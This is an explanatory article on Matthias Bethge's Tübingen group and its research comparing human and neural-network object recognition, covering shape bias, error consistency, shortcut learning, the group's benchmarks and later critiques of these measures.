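# The influence of Matthias Bethge's group on robustness, interpretability and alignment research

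## The Tübingen group, its members and the problem they studied

Matthias Bethge is a professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany. From about 2016 his laboratory worked closely with Felix Wichmann, who studies human vision there, and with Wieland Brendel, a physicist by training who came to Tübingen as Bethge's postdoctoral researcher. These three and their students, here called the Tübingen group, studied how artificial neural networks recognise objects in images. A neural network is a program that learns a skill by adjusting many numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The group's characteristic method was to show people and networks the same pictures and compare their answers.

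Three ideas from this work spread well beyond vision research. Shape bias is the degree to which a network classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else. Error consistency measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same images. Shortcut learning is the tendency of networks to learn rules that work in standard tests but fail elsewhere.

### Good on photographs, poor on noisy ones

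By the middle of the 2010s, networks trained on millions of labelled photographs could classify new photographs about as accurately as people. Robert Geirhos, then a student in Wichmann's laboratory, worked with Wichmann, Bethge and others to test whether networks still matched people as image quality declined. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) added random noise to images and had five observers and three networks sort them into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Compared with noise-free images, a noise width of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced the observers' accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%. It reduced the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network, from 89.9% to 44.0%, and that of AlexNet, an older network, from 70.0% to 19.3%. Under heavy noise, AlexNet and the third network, GoogLeNet, classified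 nearly every image as a bottle. Five observers is a small sample, but each completed 1,280 trials, and studies of this type get their precision from many measurements per person.

A network's training distribution is the population of images from which its training examples come, for instance colour photographs from the web. Its test distribution is the population from which researchers draw the images they test it on. Standard benchmarks use the same population for both, so researchers train a network on some photographs in a collection and test it on others. Test data are out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., when they differ systematically from the training data, as sketches do for a network trained only on photographs.

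An obvious remedy is to add the noise to the training data. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* by training a separate copy of ResNet-50, a standard network design, from scratch on each kind of distortion. Each network far outperformed the human observers on the distortion it was trained on, but most of the benefit disappeared on other distortions, and sometimes the training made performance worse. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance (one in 16, or 6.25%) on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, although the team judged this informally because it had no laboratory data from people on salt-and-pepper noise. Training on more kinds of distortion did not help much either.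 Networks trained on eight distortions, with one of the two noises left out, scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise alone scored over 70%.

Ordinary training could therefore teach the network design to cope with noise, provided that the engineers knew in advance which noise to expect. Outside the laboratory, they usually do not. Geirhos and colleagues gave the example of a carnival parade, where someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise the objects behind it, as a self-driving car should. Their results concern the networks of 2018. By March 2022, Geirhos had found that the gap was beginning to close and that the amount of training data mattered more than the type of model, according to the University of Tübingen's *Do machines see like humans?* (2022).

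Networks also failed on images with no visible damage. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a dog that looks untouched to a person but that a network classifies as a truck. Such examples are poorly suited to comparing people with machines, because an attacker can calculate which small change will most harm a network's performance but cannot search a person's visual system in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore turned in 2017 to psychophysics, the branch of experimental psychology that varies a physical property of a stimulus in controlled steps and measures how perception changes with it. In one experiment they lowered the contrast of the images from 100% to 1% over eight levels. The observers' accuracy fell from more than 90% to chance. VGG-16 was about as robust as the observers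 and more accurate than them at the lowest contrast, with 17.5% correct, so the human advantage did not extend to every kind of degradation.

Much of the effort went into making the comparison between people and networks fair. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it, and the observer then had a second and a half to click on a category. This procedure was meant to minimise feedback in the brain, because these networks pass information through their layers only once, in one direction. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train the networks, has 1,000 categories, including over a hundred dog breeds, but a person shown a German shepherd will normally just call it a dog. The 2018 team therefore added up a network's scores for all the breeds to get its score for "dog". By 2018 the data covered twelve distortions and 82,880 trials. People and networks did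 about equally well on minor changes of colour, and people did better on every other distortion, though only slightly better on low contrast.

### What Bethge, Wichmann and Brendel brought

Wichmann contributed expertise in measurement. According to the University of Tübingen's *Neural Information Processing* page, he trained in experimental psychology at Oxford, completed a doctorate in 1999 on how people tell contrasts apart, and has been a full professor in Tübingen since 2011. The 2018 paper's statement of contributions credits Wichmann and Geirhos with the initial idea of comparing people with networks. Geirhos and Carlos Medina Temme made the distorted images and collected the human data, and Jonas Rauber trained the networks on distortions.

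Bethge came from theoretical neuroscience. According to *Matthias Bethge*, a biography on the website of the reinsurance company Swiss Re, he won the first Bernstein Prize for Computational Neuroscience in 2006 and helped start ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. He directs the Tübingen AI Center, a joint venture of the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to the center, Philipp Hennig joined him and Bernhard Schölkopf in leading it in July 2026. Bethge's laboratory contributed expertise to the work on vision, both in what happens inside image networks and in using it to make new images.

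Brendel's main subject was robustness, meaning how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs are altered or come from a new source. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, he received his doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris in 2014, worked as a postdoc with Bethge, led his own team at the Tübingen AI Center from 2018, and led an independent group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems from 2022. He has also been a fellow of the ELLIS Institute since September 2023.

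### Separating an image's content from its style

Before the comparisons with people began, Bethge's laboratory had already developed the technique behind their best-known test images. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, took a network trained to recognise objects and used its internal responses to describe an image in two separate ways. The network consists of layers of filters, and each filter produces a map of where in the image a certain pattern occurs. For the content of an image, the method uses the maps of a higher layer, which fix the objects and their arrangement but leave the exact pixels open. For the style, it throws the locations away. It takes two filters $i$ and $j$ from the same layer, multiplies their responses at each position $k$, and adds up the products:

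$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Suppose one filter responds to blue and another to curved strokes. The sum for this pair is large in a picture full of blue curves, and it stays the same if the curves move from left to right. Together, these sums over several layers capture colour and texture but not the layout of the scene.

To repaint a photograph in the style of a painting, the program starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to reduce a weighted total of two errors, $\alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$. The first error is the mismatch with the photograph's filter maps, and the second is the mismatch with the painting's sums. Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Bethge used this method to give a view of the Tübingen riverfront the look of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The separation of content and style is imperfect, and usually no image reduces both errors to zero. With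 a heavy weight on style, hardly anything of the photograph survives. Gatys later recalled, in daily.xyz's *Neural Style Transfer* (2025), that he had doubted the combination would work at all.

The 2015 paper also proposed using the method to produce new stimuli for experiments on perception, since it varies content and appearance independently. Geirhos and others in the group later used it this way to make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

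### Who did what, and where they are now

Geirhos connects most of this work. According to the University of Tübingen's *Alumni* page, he came to Wichmann's laboratory for a short student project in January 2016, wrote a bachelor's thesis there on object recognition in people and networks, completed a doctorate in 2021 and then held a postdoctoral post shared with Brendel until June 2022. According to the university's *Tübingen alumnus Robert Geirhos receives 2023 ELLIS PhD Award* (2023), he named Wichmann, Bethge and Brendel as his most important advisers and collaborators when he won the European doctoral prize.

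Bethge shares credit for this work with others. He, Brendel and Wichmann, who has his own group at the University of Tübingen, all co-wrote the 2019 cue-conflict paper and a sequel by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. But Geirhos wrote *Beyond accuracy* (2020), the paper on error consistency, with Wichmann and Kristof Meding, another of Wichmann's doctoral students, and without Bethge or Brendel. Wichmann did not co-write *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), which presents software for generating adversarial examples.

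| Work | First author | Bethge | Wichmann | Brendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer (2015) | Gatys | yes | no | no |
| People and networks on distorted images (2017, 2018) | Geirhos | yes | yes | no |
| Cue-conflict images (2019) | Geirhos | yes | yes | yes |
| Error consistency (2020) | Geirhos | no | yes | no |
| Foolbox Native (2020) | Rauber | yes | no | yes |
| Partial success (2021) | Geirhos | yes | yes | yes |

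Three of the younger researchers now work at Google DeepMind. Geirhos is a research scientist there, according to Google Research's *Robert Geirhos*. Roland Zimmermann, who did his doctorate with Brendel on interpretability, robustness and learning theory, studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems on the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to *Roland Zimmermann*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Thaddäus Wiedemer interned at Google DeepMind in 2025 under Geirhos and Priyank Jaini, and has since announced joining the company as a research scientist while finishing a doctorate. Wiedemer's *Publications* lists a series of papers with Bethge and Brendel that study the same question in newer models. One, from 2023, examines whether CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, does well on unusual images mainly because its very large training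 set already contained similar ones.

Rauber's papers with the group deal mostly with adversarial examples. Those listed on the Brendel Lab's *Jonas Rauber* page include work on attacks that need only a model's final decision. Gatys, who took his doctorate under Bethge, moved into health research. A gallery biography, daily.xyz's *Leon Gatys*, describes him as a founding member of Apple's Health AI team and later a co-founder of PreemptiveAI, which builds models from smartphone and wearable data.

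### The laboratory's programme in late 2026

Wichmann's laboratory still studies how networks and humans differ and resemble each other in object recognition, as one of its four lines of research. Wichmann and Brendel also jointly supervise a doctoral student, Thomas Klein, who works on methods for understanding what networks have learned. Bethge's laboratory has changed its subject, and its website now describes its field as continual self-improvement, or "agents that get better with use". These agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own, and the aim is for them to keep learning once people are using them. The lab sums up this cycle as deploy, measure, remember and realign.

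This description does not mention human observers, but it has one connection to the earlier work. The 2018 paper treated noise as a lifelong learning problem, and its central test was how a system copes with a new distortion after it has mastered others. The papers the laboratory now highlights are about language models. AlgoTune (2025) tests whether they can make numerical programs run faster. PostTrainBench (2026) tests whether agents can, without human help, take over post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

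## The case for testing networks against people

Researchers compare networks with people because two systems can be equally accurate for different reasons. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, the fur and often the background all indicate a cat, so a correct answer does not reveal which of them a network used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in animal research. Rats in a maze seemed to have fine colour vision, which their eyes can barely support, because they were finding their way by the smell of the paint on the walls. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. People easily make the same mistake about a network, assuming that if it names objects as well as a person does, it must do so in the same way.

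Unusual images help because they remove some of the usual clues or set them against each other. *Beyond accuracy* cites a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers used artificial, bar-like images to work out what cells in the visual system respond to. Human observers provide the standard of comparison, since their answers establish whether a strange image is still recognisable and what most people take it to show. The results also mattered to neuroscientists, many of whom used these networks as models of human vision, because a network that reaches the right answer in a different way from people is a poor model of how they see.

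### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested two conflicting accounts of how convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition, identify objects. The common view was that these networks combine edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects such as cars. Other findings suggested that they mostly recognise textures, surface patterns such as fur. Brendel and Bethge had built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that examine an image only in small patches and cannot relate distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right answer among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

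Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which removed the objects' texture, but this could have been because the networks had trained only on photographs and the images looked unfamiliar. The team therefore made images in which shape and texture pointed to different answers. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, such as elephant skin or a picture filled with bottles. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly. The team then used style transfer to apply the textures to the objects, producing 1,280 cue-conflict images, 80 for each of 16 categories. The categories were five kinds of animal, five kinds of vehicle and six everyday objects, such as clocks and ovens.

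Ten observers classified the images by the same procedure as in the earlier experiments, seeing each one for 200 milliseconds. Their instructions stated that there was no right or wrong answer. The team calculated shape bias from the answers that matched one of the two clues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

Here $N_{shape}$ is the number of images classified by shape and $N_{texture}$ is the number classified by texture. Answers that matched neither do not count. There were many of these because a substantial share of the images was hard for both people and networks.

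People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In the paper's best-known example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as a tabby with 71.1% confidence. When the same cat was shown with elephant skin, the network classified it as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

To find out whether the network design or the training data caused this, the team built Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer revealed the object. They used a different style-transfer program from the one that made the test images, so that the network could not benefit from the quirks of a single method. On the new images, the accuracy of the BagNet with the smallest patches fell to 10.0%, which confirmed that local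 texture was no longer enough to identify the objects. A ResNet-50 trained on these images reached a shape bias of 81%.

The retrained network also coped better than the original with noise, low contrast and every other distortion the team tried except blur, although it had trained on none of them. In the group's 2018 experiments, by contrast, training on one kind of noise had hardly helped with another. However, the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both collections and then on ordinary photographs alone raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original.

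The network's design stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is good evidence that the training data produced the texture bias. It is weaker evidence that reliance on shape makes a network robust, because the paintings changed other features of the images besides texture.

### Agreement on individual mistakes

Error consistency can be measured on any set of images on which both observers make some mistakes, whereas shape bias can only be measured on images made for the purpose. Error consistency needs a correction for chance, because accurate observers agree most of the time whatever their methods. Two observers who each get 95% of the images right will agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never make a mistake on the same image.

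*Beyond accuracy* makes this correction as follows. Suppose that observers $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on a share $p_i p_j$ of the images and both wrong on a share $(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$, so the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of images that both actually got right or both got wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

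$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

If a person has 90% accuracy and a network has 80%, by chance they would both be right on 72% of the images and both wrong on 2%, for an expected agreement of 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means they always succeed and fail together. Only observers with equal accuracy can reach 1. This pair could agree on at most 90% of the images, for a κ of about 0.62.

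The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists have long used to compare the answers of different raters. Two systems that use the same strategy should make errors on the same images, so a κ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy. But a high κ does not prove that they share one, just as two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different procedures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to 16 networks and to the human data from the cue-conflict study. They used three sets of out-of-distribution images, consisting of cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. On all three, networks agreed with each other even more than people did. The highest value, 0.793, was between two networks of different families, one with 121 layers and one with 18. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on cue-conflict images and line drawings. It was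 higher on silhouettes, where it also rose with a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections, was designed mainly to match the activity of brain cells. Its makers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. But on cue-conflict images, its mistakes were no more like people's than those of ResNet-50. Its average κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.331 between people. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other.

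A network can learn to favour shape without making errors on the same images as people. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered images raised a ResNet's shape bias but lowered its error consistency with people.

### Rules that pass the usual tests

The shortcut-learning paper by Geirhos and colleagues placed texture bias within a broader theory. It treats a trained network as a decision rule, a way of assigning an answer to every possible input, and sorts these rules by the tests they pass. As an example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Each set of rules in the table contains the sets below it.

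| Set of rules | A rule in this set but not the next | Where that rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | On the training images |
| Rules that fit the training images | Memorise each training image | On new images of the same kind |
| Rules that also pass a standard test | Go by location, or count white pixels | When objects move or change size |
| The intended rule | Go by shape | On none of these |

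The network learned to use location as a shortcut. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the objects were moved. It could not have learned from the training images that people cared about shape. The same thing happens in practice. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

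Standard tests cannot expose shortcuts, because a shortcut works on the test images too. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" therefore called for routine out-of-distribution tests and set three conditions for a good one. The test images must differ clearly from the training images. There must be a definite right answer, which rules out pure white noise. The test must also be hard for current models, so researchers have to replace it as models improve. The paper also recommended trying deliberately limited models, such as BagNets, on a benchmark. If a model that cannot use the intended clues scores well, the benchmark does not measure the intended ability. The paper's general advice, adapted from a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour in 1903, is not to credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result.

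This theory describes where a shortcut can arise, but it doesn't explain why a network uses one clue over another when both would work. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a clue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two clues. One was right 90% of the time, and the other was right less often but had a stronger signal. When that signal was strong enough, networks relied on the less reliable clue more than the statistically best classifier would.

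The effect also appeared in images. A network that had to judge by the colours of a circle and a square relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. This may explain why backgrounds and textures often become shortcuts, since they cover a large part of the image. In a test with bird photographs, removing patches of the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds against misleading backgrounds.

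Purely linear networks had almost none of the bias, but a single nonlinear layer introduced it, and more layers made it stronger. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for a simplified two-layer network. Stylized-ImageNet showed that changing the data can remove a particular shortcut, but these results show that the tendency to take shortcuts comes partly from the networks themselves.

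### The gap since 2021

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 52 models, 17 sets of o.o.d. images and 85,120 trials from 90 observers. They showed the same images to several people, which the 2018 study had not done, and could therefore measure error consistency as well as accuracy. The best models now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the image sets. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. These are the averages for five of the models:

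| Model | Training images | Accuracy on o.o.d. images | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model in the study, yet its mistakes were less like people's than those of the much weaker ResNet-50. More accurate models made more human-like mistakes on only five of the 17 image sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images.

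The study also tested whether networks agree so strongly because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. On sketches, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.74 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.44 with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet instead. The difference was larger on line drawings, where the values were 0.68 and 0.10.

No model in that study matched people's shape bias, but larger models later came closer. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), which Geirhos co-authored, described Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The largest comparable model before it had 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The paper reported that ViT-22B's balance between shape and texture was the closest to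 people's so far. Researchers still use the 2019 measure, for instance in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). However, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people agreed well on the shapes in the original images (κ = 0.73) but poorly on the textures (κ = 0.29).

Training on web data raised a different problem, because the web is full of sketches and other kinds of images used in standard out-of-distribution tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues including Bethge and Brendel, measured how much this mattered for CLIP. The team labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous cases, and used most of these to train a program that sorted about 200 million more. At least 7.9% of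 the web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images only. On test sets cleaned of misplaced images, it classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, while a CLIP model trained on a random sample of the same size reached 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the first model's accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and barely changed its accuracy on natural images. An earlier study from the group had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but millions of other renditions had remained. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles therefore came from training on those styles. The proportions were stable from 4 million to 57 million training images, which suggests but does not prove that they hold for larger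 sets.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, looked for distortions that even the web would not contain. Brendel and Geirhos were among the authors, and Wichmann provided the laboratory for the human tests. The team designed six distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with hundreds of small stickers. On one statistical measure of the distance between image collections, the new images scored about 70 against a large web collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, an older and widely used set of distorted images. The distortions were therefore probably new to the models, though nobody can check every training image.

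The team tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best model averaged 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. Two general-purpose models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. People had two and a half seconds to look, compared with only 200 milliseconds in the earlier experiments, so a lack of viewing time is a less likely reason for the models' lead.

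The models' lead varied with the type of distortion. The best person beat every model listed in the paper's main results on mosaics, and narrowly on images broken up by digital glitches. Models were far ahead where shapes or stickers hid most of the object, possibly because they used parts of the background that people ignored, which would itself be a shortcut. The result does not contradict the findings on CLIP, which concern a change of style and a fairly small model. A CLIP model of similar size scored 36.4% on the new distortions, well below the average person.

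Models had overtaken people in accuracy, but their mistakes had not become more like people's. Error consistency between the two stayed below about 0.45, in the same range as in 2021. In 2018, networks that scored better on distorted images were catching up with people, but Li and colleagues concluded that a better score now meant a network was becoming less like them.

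## Objections to the comparison with people, and the replies

Researchers inside and outside the Tübingen group have since questioned its measurements and the aim behind them. The best-known result, ordinary networks' bias toward texture, has become one of the most disputed.

### What cue-conflict images measure

A cue-conflict image makes a network choose between shape and texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the network does not necessarily depend on the chosen cue in ordinary photographs, since that cue may simply be more conspicuous in the cue-conflict image. They also criticised the images. The "texture" of a chair or a clock includes colours and pieces of outline, and style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the picture than shape does. The human observers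 had answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one clue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the outlines of smaller parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that mostly keeps edges. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written category names. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

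| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relied mainly on local shape. Better training removed much of this weakness without changing the network's design.

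Their method also has problems, several of which they acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges that may themselves lower a network's accuracy. Some modern training methods also cut up or mask images, which could have prepared networks for the shuffled ones. The results also support part of the original finding, that older networks depended on local detail more than people do. Smoothing the texture lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%. The two teams partly disagree about what to call that detail. In the cue-conflict study, a picture filled with bottles counted as a texture, but by the later definitions the outline of each bottle is local shape.

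*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* adds an objection to the shape bias score. The score is a ratio, so a network that recognises the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% scores 80%, the same as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures. Many of the cues were also hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet category instead of only the 16 in the experiment, they named the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%.

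The same study proposes replacing the cue-conflict images with 6,000 images of objects that people recognise mainly by shape, such as an hourglass, or mainly by texture, such as brain coral. It scores shape and texture recognition separately, by how high the network ranks the right answer. An ordinary ResNet-50 relied on shape and texture about equally, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, the new images present each cue in as pure a form as possible, so they test which cues a network can recognise more than which it follows when cues conflict.

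The information in a network's internal responses can differ a great deal from the information its answers rely on. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained simple classifiers to read the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from AlexNet's internal responses. The classifiers recovered the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, although AlexNet's own answers favoured texture. A better experiment would adjust the strength of shape and texture separately until people found both equally easy to recognise, and then record which one each network followed.

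### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

The full title of the 2018 cue-conflict paper states that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The main evidence was a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, but that training could have raised both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% without using paintings. Engineers usually train networks on random crops of photographs, some covering as little as 8% of the picture, and these often cut off an object's outline. The team used larger crops, randomly changed the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. These changes also raised the network's accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 30.5%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%.

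Shape bias and accuracy on sketches did not rise together, so this supports the claim less than it first appears to. Changing the colours alone produced 5.7 of the 8.1 percentage points gained on sketches but raised shape bias only to 25.8%. The last steps raised shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2% but did not improve accuracy on sketches.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the claim more directly. They trained copies of a small network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories, adding a different kind of altered image for each copy. Some copies trained on edge maps, outline drawings that a program makes from photographs, and others on images repainted in the style of paintings, as in Stylized-ImageNet. Each copy classified about 87% of ordinary photographs correctly. The team then tested the copies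 on 100 cue-conflict images and on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and frost. The table's shape bias column applies the Tübingen group's formula to the team's counts.

| Altered images used in training | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
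| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave more answers by shape than the one trained on repainted photographs, but it was much less robust. The ratio puts these two networks in the opposite order, but the conclusion holds with either score. Training on edge maps greatly increased the use of shape and slightly reduced robustness, while the most robust network had only a moderate shape bias.

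Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles had made the networks robust and that shape bias was a by-product. Repainting images in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings. In another experiment, they retrained only the settings that rescale signals between the ordinary network's layers, using blurred images, and its accuracy on such images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network had therefore already learned features that survive blur, but had given them too little weight.

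In a wider comparison, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) also found no general link between shape bias and generalization across 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Versions with more shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among the versions not trained to resist adversarial examples, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, but it did not predict accuracy on corrupted images. The versions trained to resist adversarial examples did best on renditions and against new attacks when they used shape and texture about equally.

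Correlations of this kind also depend on which networks researchers choose. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that among networks with the same training but different designs, those with more shape bias on the cue-conflict images are more accurate on ordinary photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite when they varied the training. Experiments that separate the two effects, like those of Mummadi and colleagues, are better evidence, though theirs used fairly small networks. Relying on shape may well help with drawings, which offer little else to go by, but there is little sign that it protects a network against noise, blur or bad weather.

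### How finely error consistency can rank models

The most detailed criticism of error consistency came from the group itself. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) examined how unequal accuracies limit κ and how much κ varies by chance. Brendel and Wichmann worked on it, as did Kristof Meding, a co-author of the original paper on the measure.

Two observers with different accuracies must differ on some images, however similar their methods. For accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, with $c_{exp}$ again standing for the agreement expected by chance, the highest possible value of κ is

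$$\kappa_{max} = \frac{1 - |p_i - p_j| - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

In the earlier example of a person with 90% accuracy and a network with 80%, this ceiling is about 0.62. If the network's accuracy falls to 50%, the ceiling drops to 0.20. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is always zero.

Two people usually have similar accuracies, so they can reach higher scores with each other than with a much weaker or stronger network. Some of the gap between people and machines therefore comes from the formula. This also makes the low score of Noisy Student, the most accurate model in the group's 2021 study, harder to interpret, because a network that outperforms people can score as less like them just by making fewer mistakes.

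Klein and colleagues also gave κ a more concrete meaning. Suppose a network copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some images and responds independently on the rest. If the network and the person are equally accurate, κ equals the share of copied results. If their accuracies differ, this holds only when the person is right exactly half the time. Ideally, then, researchers would make the images hard enough that people get half of them wrong.

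Measured values of κ also vary by chance. Klein and colleagues estimated this variation by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing trials at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time. In simulations with 400 trials, the middle 95% of the results spanned about 0.2, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. Single conditions in that study had between 160 and 640 images.

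The team then applied the method to the study's final averages, which combine many conditions and are more precise. People still agreed with each other more than the models agreed with people, so that gap is probably real. But every model's range overlapped with its neighbours' ranges in the ranking, so ResNet-50's tiny lead over ViT-L is not meaningful. The broad order was more stable, and on average about 94% of model pairs kept the same order when the team resampled the data.

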